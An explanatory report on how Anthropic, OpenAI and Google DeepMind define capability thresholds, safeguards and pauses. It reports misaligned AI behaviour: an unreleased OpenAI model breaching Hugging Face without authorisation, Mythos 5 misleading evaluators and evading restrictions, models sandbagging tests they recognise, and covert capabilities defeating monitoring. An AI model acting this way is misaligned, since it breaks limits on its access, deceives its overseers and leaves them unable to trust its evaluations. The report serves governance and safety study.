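# AI labs' safety frameworks: when they require a pause, and how safety and capability work share resources

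## What safety frameworks are and how they arose

A safety framework is a document in which an AI company states which safeguards its most advanced models require, depending on what they can do. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), OpenAI has the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind has the Frontier Safety Framework. Safeguards are measures that lower the risk from a model, such as filters against misuse, monitoring, training that makes the model behave as intended, and security for its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run). The frameworks deal with the most serious dangers, such as help with biological weapons or an AI system that escapes human control. Companies handle bias, bad advice and other everyday harms mostly through other policies.

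A safety framework's practical effect depends on whether it ever makes a company stop something, and on what the company spends to avoid having to stop.

### Where a company can stop

A model passes through several stages. In pretraining, the first and largest, it learns from enormous datasets to predict text and other data. In reinforcement learning (RL), which comes later, it attempts tasks, such as writing a program that passes a set of tests, and training strengthens the behavior that earned a reward. Then the company's staff start using the model in their work (internal deployment), and finally the company releases it to outside users (external deployment). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) groups all training into one "research" stage. The company requires a safety review before a model advances to internal deployment and another before public release.

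A lab can pause one stage of work on a model while continuing others. A company that withholds a release may go on training the model and using it internally, and a company that halts an RL run can keep selling its existing models. Readers therefore learn little from a statement that a lab "paused" unless it specifies the stage. Danger can also begin well before release, since someone may steal the weights of an unreleased model, and a model in training may already have tools it could use to do damage. OpenAI relies most on isolation and monitoring during training, because that is when it is least sure how the model will behave.

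All of these stages run on compute, the processing capacity that trains, tests and runs models. Advanced chips, and the data centres and electricity behind them, are expensive and slow to obtain, and a chip running a safety test cannot train the next model at the same time. Safety and capability work also compete for engineers, because few know how to train a leading model, and testing, monitoring or aligning one takes largely the same skills. When OpenAI tightened its rules in August 2026, its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) listed the compute, engineering work and research delays that the change involved. Amelia Glaese, the company's vice president of research and safety, said that staff could not proceed with their workloads until the training runs met the new requirements, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after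 AI agents hacked startup*.

Safety projects also compete with each other for resources. In May 2026 Anthropic postponed the first phase of a project on extreme security from 15 May to 30 September because it wanted the same resources for another of its safety goals, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026). Safety and capability work can also overlap. For example, training a model to follow instructions faithfully makes it both safer and easier to sell. Compute alone is a poor measure of effort, since some safety research needs human expertise more than chips. Anthropic attached this caveat to its own figures, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*.

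### Conditional commitments

The core of a safety framework is the conditional commitment, a promise of the form "if a model can do X, we will not proceed until safeguard Y is in place". A complete commitment specifies the capability, the safeguard and the stage to be paused.

The first version of the Preparedness Framework is a good example. OpenAI (2023) committed to scoring each model's risk as low, medium, high or critical in several areas, both with and without safeguards. With its safeguards in place, a model had to score medium or below before OpenAI could release it. If it scored high, OpenAI could keep developing it but not release it. If it scored critical, OpenAI could not develop it further until better safeguards lowered the score.

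A conditional commitment differs from a fixed budget share. A company that promises a tenth of its compute to safety work owes that tenth every month, whether its models are harmless or dangerous, and it can keep the promise while releasing a model whose safeguards fail. Under a conditional commitment, which sets no amount, the company may owe almost nothing while its models stay below the threshold. Once a model crosses it, the company must put in whatever resources the safeguard needs, or wait. Making both promises could be useful, since a company that has made only the conditional one may reach the threshold with the safeguard half built.

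A general pledge, such as a promise to develop AI responsibly, has no trigger, so no one could show that the company broke it on a particular day. Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of dated safety goals, is more exact, but Anthropic describes the goals as targets it will grade itself on rather than hard commitments. Missing one does not require the company to delay a training run or release.

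Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) describes itself as a "voluntary framework", and the board can amend it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. Laws in California, New York and the European Union now require large developers to publish frameworks of this kind, and a company cannot repeal those laws. OpenAI covers its legal duties and its own commitments in separate documents. In May 2026, it published its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) to explain how it meets the Californian and European rules, and said that its Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. The scope of the *Frontier Governance Framework* depends on compute thresholds written into law. According to the document, OpenAI's own rules do not use these thresholds and may define catastrophic risk differently.

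### The theory behind the first framework

Anthropic published the first RSP on 19 September 2023, when language models were essentially chat programs. The company was writing rules for dangers its models did not yet pose. It described two sets of safeguards in detail, AI Safety Levels 2 and 3 (ASL-2 and ASL-3), and left the later levels largely undefined, planning to define them once it knew more about what stronger models could do.

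Anthropic (2026) later gave its reasons for making such a promise early, starting with the effect inside the company. If a launch depends on a safeguard, the people who want to launch have a reason to build the safeguard, and to start in good time. Anthropic called this a "forcing function". Without such a rule, a company can always put safety work off until after the next release.

Anthropic hoped that rivals would adopt similar policies, and that these would become industry standards or inform legislation. It also hoped that the thresholds would serve as warnings. When a model reached one, Anthropic would apply the safeguards itself and take the evidence to governments and competitors. Some of the later safeguards it promised, such as protection against misuse by the most capable states, looked difficult or impossible for one company. From the start, Anthropic was counting on governments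 to help by the time it needed these safeguards, though none had yet offered.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes one way the copying works. Many recruits join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and he recalls asking them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. After a few candidates have done so, he says, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. This is an interested party's anecdote, but the mechanism is plausible because skilled staff are scarce and can choose where they work. Amodei concedes that there is a tension, because the leading company has the strongest pull on rivals, but a safety-minded company that stays in the lead also speeds up the field.

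Some of this came true. Anthropic credits the RSP with pushing it to develop better classifiers, programs that screen what users ask and what the model answers, and it activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025. The claim that the RSP caused this work is Anthropic's own. The RSP's influence on rivals is easier to check. OpenAI's framework of December 2023 acknowledged the organisations that had published Responsible Scaling Policies and encouraged others to adopt similar approaches. Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, writing for the research centre GovAI, count eleven other companies that have followed Anthropic, and they trace the Californian, New York and European rules in part to these frameworks (*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*).

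The thresholds worked badly in practice. Anthropic found that its models could come close to a threshold without anyone being able to establish whether they had crossed it. It applied the safeguards anyway, as a precaution, but this uncertainty was a weak argument to put to governments, which moved slowly. Williams and Freund also report Anthropic's argument that the old policy gave the company a reason not to declare a threshold crossed, because doing so would bring costly safeguards or even a pause. The policy was meant to speed up safeguards, but it could just as easily encourage doubts about the measurements.

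### The versions from 2023 to 2026

Governments took up the idea within weeks. The UK government prepared *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* for the first AI safety summit, held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The document described "responsible capability scaling", in which companies would set risk thresholds in advance, commit to measures at each threshold, and be ready to pause development or deployment if those measures were not in place. OpenAI's beta Preparedness Framework followed on 18 December. Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024, a few days before the next summit, in Seoul.

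Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at Seoul. Each agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable. They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if no safeguard could keep its risk below the threshold. This was the strongest form of the conditional commitment, and it now covered many more developers than the three that had started the practice. But the commitments were voluntary, and the signatories set their own thresholds. In its progress report for Paris, OpenAI (2025) pointed to the framework it had published in December 2023, five months before Seoul.

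The next revisions mostly replaced fixed rules with judgement. RSP 2.0, of October 2024, dropped tests specified in advance and required Anthropic to make a case that a model was far enough from each threshold. It also lengthened the interval between full assessments from three months to six. Anthropic said that good tests go out of date quickly and that the shorter interval had led to hurried work. Version 2.1, of March 2025, dropped a promise to define the tests for each next level by the time models reached the current one. Version 2.2, of May 2025, the month ASL-3 came into use, removed sophisticated insiders from the attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop. Each change may be sensible, but it is harder for an outsider to show that a company broke a rule when the rule calls for judgement. The central promise stayed in place throughout. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version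 2.2* (2025) still opened with a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (15 April 2025) replaced the four risk levels with two capability thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before it deploys a model that reaches High. For a model that reaches Critical, it must have them during development too. The company also moved persuasion out of the framework and added a clause that allows it to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Google DeepMind revised its framework in February 2025 and again that September.

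RSP 3.0, dated 24 February 2026, was a complete rewrite. Anthropic separated what it would do on its own from what it recommended for the whole industry. It also dropped its commitment to pause, arguing that a company pausing alone could let less careful developers take the lead. In exchange, it promised the Roadmap and regular risk reports, which are published assessments of the danger its models pose and of how well its safeguards work. Four smaller revisions followed in under five months. In the first, Anthropic (2026) stated explicitly that it could still pause when the policy did not require it. The others gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust a say over outside reviews and changed the thresholds for novel chemical and biological weapons and for automated research.

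In July an unreleased OpenAI model acted without authorisation and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Separately, early evidence suggested that a coming model, Astra, might reach the Preparedness Framework's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. On 18 August OpenAI said that it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". Axios, in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), reported that a rewrite was already under way, but in its own post OpenAI promised only to "evolve" the document.

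| Framework | Earlier versions | Latest known version, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | 1.0 (September 2023), 2.0 (October 2024), 2.1 and 2.2 (March and May 2025), 3.0 to 3.3 (February to May 2026) | 3.4, effective 8 July 2026 |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Beta (December 2023) | Revision of 15 April 2025; replacement announced, none known to have appeared |
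| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework | First version (May 2024), second (February 2025) | Third version, September 2025; a later revision is possible |

OpenAI's safety practice now goes beyond its written framework. By November 2026 the company had introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for its intended use, and had asked for stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. It announced these requirements in blog posts, so understanding what OpenAI has promised requires reading both the posts and the framework, which is nineteen months older.

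Anthropic's RSP may also change soon. In early November the company was considering an update to preserve human control over the development of its most advanced models, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, which cites TechCrunch. Anthropic's Roadmap of 19 October also includes a plan for a policy framework on the pace of AI development. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) describes this framework as an addition to policies that deal only with the release of dangerous models.

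## Capability thresholds and the safeguards they require

A capability threshold describes something a model can do, or can help a person do, that would make severe harm noticeably more likely. A model can reach a threshold without misbehaving and before anyone has been harmed. Whether a model is judged to have reached one therefore depends heavily on how the company words the threshold and who makes the decision.

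### The thresholds in the current texts

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers only "severe harm", which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI's legal duties start at a much lower threshold. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out those duties, counts any single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses as a catastrophe. An attack that killed 500 people and injured few others would meet this definition, but it would not be severe harm under the Preparedness Framework unless it also did enormous economic damage.

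OpenAI sets thresholds in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (using a model to speed up AI research). To qualify, a danger must be plausible, measurable and severe. It must also be new, meaning that nobody could have done the same thing with the tools of 2021, and its harm must be immediate or impossible to undo. OpenAI studies five other abilities as "research categories", including undermining safeguards and deliberately doing badly on tests, but has set no thresholds for them.

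In each of the three areas, a model reaches High when it significantly worsens an existing danger, and Critical when it could create a new kind of danger with no ready precedent. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now at version 3.4, has four separate thresholds instead of graded levels, and none of them concerns cybersecurity.

| Area | OpenAI: High | OpenAI: Critical | Anthropic: RSP 3.4 |
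|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Gives novices with basic technical training meaningful help, beyond the tools of 2021, so that they can create a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process of making a biological threat without human help | Known weapons: significantly helps people with, say, an undergraduate science degree to obtain and use a weapon that could cause a catastrophe. New weapons: can replace the world-leading specialist whom a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit |
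| Cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems without human help, or carries out novel attacks on hardened targets when given only a broad goal | None |
| AI research | Is worth as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, against a 2024 baseline | Outperforms human research scientists, or delivers a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months running | Could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or AI progress doubles for reasons that probably relate to automated research |
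| Sabotage by the model itself | None (research categories only) | None (research categories only) | Has enough access, trust and capacity for subterfuge that it could plausibly raise the odds of a later global catastrophe |

Anthropic's threshold for AI research is a doubling of the pace of progress, while OpenAI's Critical threshold is a fivefold speed-up.

The safeguards that OpenAI requires also vary by area. If a model reaches High in biology, OpenAI must secure its weights and protect against misuse before releasing it. If a model reaches High in cybersecurity, OpenAI must also protect against the model itself misbehaving once staff use it on a large scale. For High in self-improvement, OpenAI requires only security controls. The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* tentatively recommends protection against misbehaviour there too. That seems right, since a model that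 speeds up AI research does most of that work inside the company. OpenAI has not yet specified any safeguards for Critical models. In April 2025 it expected to update the framework before a model reached Critical, but it had not done so by August 2026, when the early evidence about Astra emerged.

Anthropic changed its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons between February and May 2026. In version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), released in February, a model crossed the threshold if it could significantly help, for example, a moderately resourced team with expert backing to cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. Since version 3.3, released in May, damage comparable to COVID-19 has been enough, but the model must be able to replace one of the world's few hundred or so leading specialists. Anthropic called this a clarification, according to *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold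 Clarification*, an entry in ConductAtlas' third-party record of changes to companies' terms. However, a model that greatly helps an expert team but can't replace such a specialist would not cross the new threshold, though it might have crossed the old one.

Google DeepMind uses the term "critical capability level" for a level at which a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Its September 2025 framework sets such levels for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, AI research and harmful manipulation. The harmful manipulation category is close to the persuasion category that OpenAI had dropped five months earlier.

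Meta and xAI have used thresholds of a different kind. Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 starts from catastrophic outcomes and bases its thresholds on whether a model would uniquely enable someone to bring one about. The same ability can therefore count against a model one year but not the next, once other tools offer it. xAI's framework of August 2025 set thresholds as test scores. A model had to answer fewer than one in 20 requests for restricted information and be dishonest less than half the time on a benchmark called MASK. Anyone with the tests can check whether a model meets these thresholds. But the scores measure how a model behaves with its safeguards on, and reveal little about what someone who stole the weights could do after removing those safeguards.

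### How a company judges that a model has crossed a threshold

OpenAI begins with automated tests and decides in advance what score on each would suggest that a model may have reached a threshold. If it needs more evidence, it asks experts to probe the model or commissions slower studies, such as laboratory trials. An internal Safety Advisory Group then weighs the results and makes a recommendation to the company's leadership. Under the framework, the group uses "holistic judgment", so a high score alone does not determine its recommendation.

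A model can fail a test even when it has the capability being tested. It may refuse to answer, the testers may write poor prompts, or it may lack a tool that a determined attacker would give it. Companies therefore try to draw out a model's full ability, which they call elicitation. OpenAI tests a version that almost never refuses, at its most capable settings and with the best supporting software available, and still treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do.

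The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that testing is meant to find an upper bound on a model's capabilities. A company could estimate that bound by adding a margin for whatever better elicitation might uncover, but the Preparedness Framework has no such margin. OpenAI's later *Frontier Governance Framework* mentions safety margins but does not give their size.

Safety margins are hard to establish. Anthropic's first policy included a buffer for a sixfold increase in scale. In October 2024, Anthropic admitted that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish that buffer, and that its techniques could not confidently predict one. The same review found that some tests had left out basic elicitation, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts.

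More capable models are also harder to evaluate because they may recognise that they are being tested. Anthropic acknowledged in August 2026 that this may happen more often than its researchers can detect, according to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. A model that recognises a test might deliberately underperform (sandbag), either on a person's instructions or for reasons of its own, such as to get released or avoid monitoring. OpenAI responds to sandbagging by finding an elicitation method that overcomes it or, failing that, by assuming a cautious upper limit on what the model can do.

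Companies have often acted before they had proof that a model had crossed a threshold. OpenAI has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule that out, even without direct evidence. Anthropic did the same when it first applied its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025. This rule makes sense because failing a test is more informative than passing one. If a model cannot troubleshoot a laboratory procedure even after thorough elicitation, it probably cannot guide a novice through making a weapon. But a model that passes a written test might still be of little use to a novice at the bench. Once a model passes all the written tests, the company no longer has evidence that it is below the threshold, even though the results don't prove that it is above.

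There is a strong case for caution, because treating a harmless model as dangerous costs money and annoys some users, while treating a dangerous model as harmless could lead to many deaths. A good enough experiment could settle whether a model can guide a novice through making a weapon. But the rule requires the company to decide whether it can exclude that possibility, which depends on how sure its decision-makers want to be. Neither OpenAI's framework nor Anthropic's gives a figure for the required confidence, so two careful people could look at the same results and disagree.

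In February 2026, Anthropic's policy had a threshold for models that could fully automate entry-level AI research. The company decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but conceded that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". In addition to these assessments, Anthropic published a report on the risk that the model would sabotage its work. The report resembled the case the company would have had to make if the model had crossed the threshold.

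### The case of Anthropic's AI research threshold

The current version of that threshold is even harder to apply. RSP 3.0 set it at a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one year. Some readers wondered whether this meant that researchers would become twice as productive. In version 3.1, Anthropic clarified that it meant doubling the rate of progress in AI capabilities. This is a higher bar, because doubling researchers' productivity does not necessarily double the rate of progress.

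Doubling the rate of progress means squaring the yearly gain. In Anthropic's example, the compute used in training triples in an ordinary year and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a combined ninefold gain. At twice that rate, a company makes two years' progress in one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

Under version 3.4, Anthropic considers the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. It also considers the threshold met if there is "dramatic acceleration", which has two conditions:

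- Anthropic must "observe or expect" a doubling of the rate of progress. The comparison is with the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and also with the fastest rate it has sustained without such help over at least three generations of models.
- It must be plausible that automated research accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, so that progress would probably speed up further if the trend continued.

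The best outside evidence comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), the Berkeley nonprofit that first proposed responsible scaling policies. METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, with access to training data, compute figures, staff and the test results of unreleased models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR concluded Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate is very uncertain, and METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

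Much of the estimate is based on Anthropic's index, which combines many benchmarks. Since October 2025 the company's scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Unreleased models raised the figure. When Anthropic released Haiku 5.5, it reported a speed-up of 1.7, which excluded the newest of those models. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and attributed roughly 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI in research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that, in informal polls, staff using the most capable internal model estimated that they were around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR treated those answers as very weak evidence. The gap between 12 and 2 also shows why the clarification in version 3.1 mattered.

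Whether an observed doubling of this kind meets the threshold is a close call. Anthropic's threshold concerns capabilities as a whole, while the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and METR warned that the index may overstate real improvement. METR also thought that progress from 2023 to 2025 might have been unusually slow. If so, the pace has not doubled relative to the fastest period, which is one of the comparisons the policy requires.

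The 80% figure also makes the result depend heavily on the choice of baseline. If progress is running at twice the old rate and AI accounts for four-fifths of the gain, the remaining fifth would have raised the pace to 1.2 times the old rate without AI. The current pace is about 1.7 times that, so on METR's central estimates Anthropic is some way short of double the rate it would expect without AI. These estimates are too uncertain to settle the matter.

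The words "or expect" make the threshold much easier to meet. METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next 12 months, although it was not confident about this. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, read the report alongside Anthropic's policy and thought that the company had already crossed the line, as Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, records. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors.)

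In its August risk report, Anthropic said it did not believe its models had reached the threshold, according to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*. By early November, it was warning investors in its prospectus that they might reach it imminently, and on 10 November it told investors that the threshold had been met. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic based this decision on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on anything it had observed in current ones. A day earlier, Anthropic had published an assessment saying it did not believe Claude Mythos 5.2 met the threshold, though it called that judgement uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since the assessment concerns a single model and the statement to investors concerns the direction of the company's research. RSP 3.0 tied the threshold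 to what "a model" could do, but version 3.4 allows the company's pace to count as well.

The declaration may have come late. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold, almost four months before Anthropic announced it. According to UA.News' *Anthropic may near AI self-improvement threshold*, the company told investors that it had not always noticed a significant acceleration immediately and might fail to notice one in time in the future.

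Outsiders cannot easily check any of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative from the public version of METR's findings. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He defended the redactions by saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The concern about other developers is reasonable if the speed-up is itself the danger. But the redactions also mean the public has to trust METR on the most important number, and METR acknowledged that this was more trust than is ideal.

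Crossing this threshold does not by itself require Anthropic to stop anything. The company's plan for this stage is mostly work it had already started. It will fund ambitious security research and log all critical AI development activity, using AI to search the logs for threats from outsiders, employees and the models. It will also assess its models' alignment systematically and get better at finding ways around its own safeguards. Anthropic met the last of these goals on 6 October, nearly three months early, with an automated system that it compared with the participants in its bug bounty programme.

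Anthropic recommends a much tougher standard for the whole industry. A developer at this threshold should have a strong argument that even a leading state could not steal the model or use it to cause a catastrophe. It should also be able to show that no employee, including the chief executive, could get around the rules on use, and that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own. Anthropic must report whether it believes it meets this standard, but it has not promised to meet it alone.

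Anthropic's duty to seek outside review becomes stricter when a risk report covers a "highly capable" model and redactions would keep a reader from judging the conclusions. It must then have an outside organisation review a nearly complete version. The reviewer must have no financial interest in the company, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the choice. But a model counts as highly capable only if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the threshold. In November the company concluded that its pace of research had crossed the threshold but denied that its newest released model had, so the policy, read literally, may not yet require the review. Anthropic has invited reviews anyway. METR (2026) assessed the section on automated research in the February risk report, and in May it expected Anthropic to revise the public text.

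### What counts as a sufficient safeguard

Once a model crosses a threshold, OpenAI has to judge whether its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. Staff first list the ways the harm could occur, then choose how to measure each safeguard's effectiveness and what result it must reach. The Safety Advisory Group judges all of this together, taking into account the danger that other companies' models already pose. The process can produce quite definite targets, but OpenAI sets them case by case and the framework contains none.

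The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that sufficiently minimising the risk would be the right standard for any danger, so the phrase does not specify how much assurance OpenAI needs. The biology threshold is similarly unclear about whether a model must enable one novice in 10,000 or every novice to create a weapon. OpenAI also accepts several kinds of evidence that a model will not turn against its developer, including good behaviour in tests. But a model that took a catastrophic action only very rarely could pass those tests and still take it after release.

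Anthropic used to have a more definite standard. In early 2025, its *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to release a model that had crossed a capability threshold only after applying the ASL-3 safeguards and confirming that the model did not need anything stronger. ASL-3 is a set of concrete measures, including classifiers that block dangerous requests, limits on who may bypass them, rewards for people who find weaknesses, and security controls. An inspector can check whether these measures exist but may learn much less about the remaining danger, because attackers can know a way around them even when all of them are in place. Version 3.4 of the policy keeps ASL-3 as a minimum for biological and chemical weapons. It requires classifiers at least as robust as the first ones Anthropic built, but the company does not guarantee that they will stop every attacker.

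In a safety case, the developer starts from the claim that a system is safe enough, divides it into smaller claims, and gives evidence for each, so that a critic can find the weak step. Anthropic practised this in 2025 to prepare for duties that its policy might later impose. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that there was a very low but not fully negligible risk that the company's deployed models would act on their own in ways that substantially contributed to a later catastrophe. Anthropic published the report with an internal review and an independent one by METR. A safety case can address dangers that no checklist anticipated, but its value depends heavily on who judges the argument.

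The risk reports under RSP 3 contain arguments like those in a safety case, but Anthropic must also explain whether the benefits of its models justify the risks. A safety case fails if the system is not safe enough, whereas under RSP 3 Anthropic could find that the risk was high and continue because it believed that the benefits were greater or that rivals would create much the same danger anyway. If the comparison with rivals plays a major role in the decision, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. Anthropic has also promised to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if other companies' models pose as much risk.

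In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic's policy comes down to trust because it is built on "strong argument" and the company can rewrite it at any time. Anthropic partly agrees. It acknowledges in the policy that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment, and suggests that third parties should eventually decide which arguments are adequate.

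### METR's October 2026 review

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, is an example of such an argument. It covers Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased system called Model 2. Anthropic rated the risk from misaligned models as "low", up from "very low" in February, after tests in which Mythos 5 sometimes misled its evaluators or tried to get around restrictions, according to ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」*.

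Anthropic claims that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do serious harm without anyone noticing. It expects little harm from the misalignment it already knows about, and considers it very unlikely that a model has severe, undetected misalignment that affects its behaviour everywhere. If a model did have such misalignment, Anthropic thinks it only "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe. Several things would have to go wrong at once, which would be more reassuring if these claims were fully independent. But a model with strong covert capabilities could also recognise tests and evade monitoring, which would weaken the evidence for the other claims. Anthropic acknowledges as a limitation of the report that its models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes.

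METR examined this part of the report in its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 20 October. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz wrote that METR questioned the method but affirmed that the risk was low. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right about its models as of July, mainly because those models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. METR gave less weight to the company's safeguards and alignment training.

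METR was much harsher about the argument itself. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

An outside reviewer therefore accepted the report's conclusion but not much of the case for it. RSP 3.4 allows for this at an early stage, when an argument about misalignment may "rely heavily on capability limitations". But two weeks later METR estimated that Anthropic's capabilities were growing about twice as fast as before, so a verdict that depends on the limits of the July models may not hold for long. To reach the same verdict on a much stronger model, Anthropic would need better evidence about its alignment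 and monitoring, the parts of the case METR found weakest.

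## What the frameworks say about pausing

When a model may have crossed a threshold and its safeguards are not ready, the company may have to withhold one feature from some customers or stop a whole training run, depending on the framework. Companies and journalists call any such measure a "pause".

### From a restricted release to a delayed pretraining run

The mildest step is for a company to restrict a release, either by offering the model only to users it trusts or by blocking dangerous subjects for everyone else. In August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were both releasing models to selected partners first, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). A restricted release still earns the company some money and lets it learn how outsiders use the model. If the company withholds the release altogether, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra, it gives up both, although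 its staff may still be able to use the model.

Delaying internal use can slow the company's research, because its staff increasingly use its newest models for that research. It is also the first of these steps that addresses a model misbehaving inside the company.

A company can also suspend the RL workloads it considers unsafe and let the rest continue. A workload is a single job on the company's machines, such as a training run in which the model writes and executes code. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI reviewed its workloads one at a time to decide which could safely resume.

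Stopping a whole run disrupts more work. Labs save copies of a model as it trains, so they can usually resume a stopped run, but in the meantime they have to find other work for the chips and staff. A company can also hold off on starting a run, as OpenAI did in August with its largest planned RL run. Delaying the next pretraining run is usually the most disruptive step, since RL, internal use and release of the new model must all wait for it.

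The order is only rough. Withholding a flagship product for six months could easily cost more than stopping a training run for two weeks.

### Anthropic's policy before and after February 2026

In the first RSP, Anthropic committed to pause both development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level, as Williams and Freund describe. Version 2.2, the last before the rewrite, contains the most detailed form of that promise.

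Under version 2.2, if Anthropic could not show that a model was far enough below a threshold, the company would "act as though the model has surpassed" it. The required response depended on which safeguards were missing. ASL-3 had two parts, a Deployment Standard against misuse and a Security Standard against theft of model weights.

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, "may approve" interim measures first, if these gave the same level of assurance as the required safeguards but were quicker to set up. Such measures could include blocking certain answers, passing a dangerous subject to a weaker model, or storing the weights on an isolated network. If no interim measure was good enough, Anthropic committed to withdrawing a released model and replacing it with a weaker one. It also committed to deleting the weights if it could not secure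 them, which is more drastic than any pause because it destroys the product of the training run. Anthropic expected to need these restrictions only rarely.

The clause on training was also binding: "we will pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard". It applied when a model in pretraining became at least as capable as one already requiring that standard. Anthropic planned to compare the two models by effective compute, which converts a gain in performance into the extra training compute that would have produced it. Anthropic could resume training once it had implemented the standard and established that it was sufficient for the new model.

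A footnote narrowed the clause considerably by letting training continue once the Security Standard was met, even if the protections against misuse were unfinished. This makes sense if an unreleased model is dangerous only when someone steals it. But the model might also do damage by itself during training or testing, a risk that is hard to dismiss after an unreleased OpenAI model breached another company's systems in July 2026.

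Anthropic had not yet defined the safeguards for the highest thresholds, which called for ASL-4. It promised to do so "at minimum before training or deploying any model that reaches that threshold". Read strictly, this promise prohibited Anthropic from training such a model until it had at least defined the safeguards.

RSP 3.0 replaced all of this. In version 3.4, Anthropic promises that it "will delay" development and deployment only in an appendix about competitors, and only in two situations:

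- Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or is about to have one, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. "Highly capable" means over the AI research threshold. Anthropic will delay until it has a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk. Anthropic will delay until its own safety measures are at least as good as theirs.

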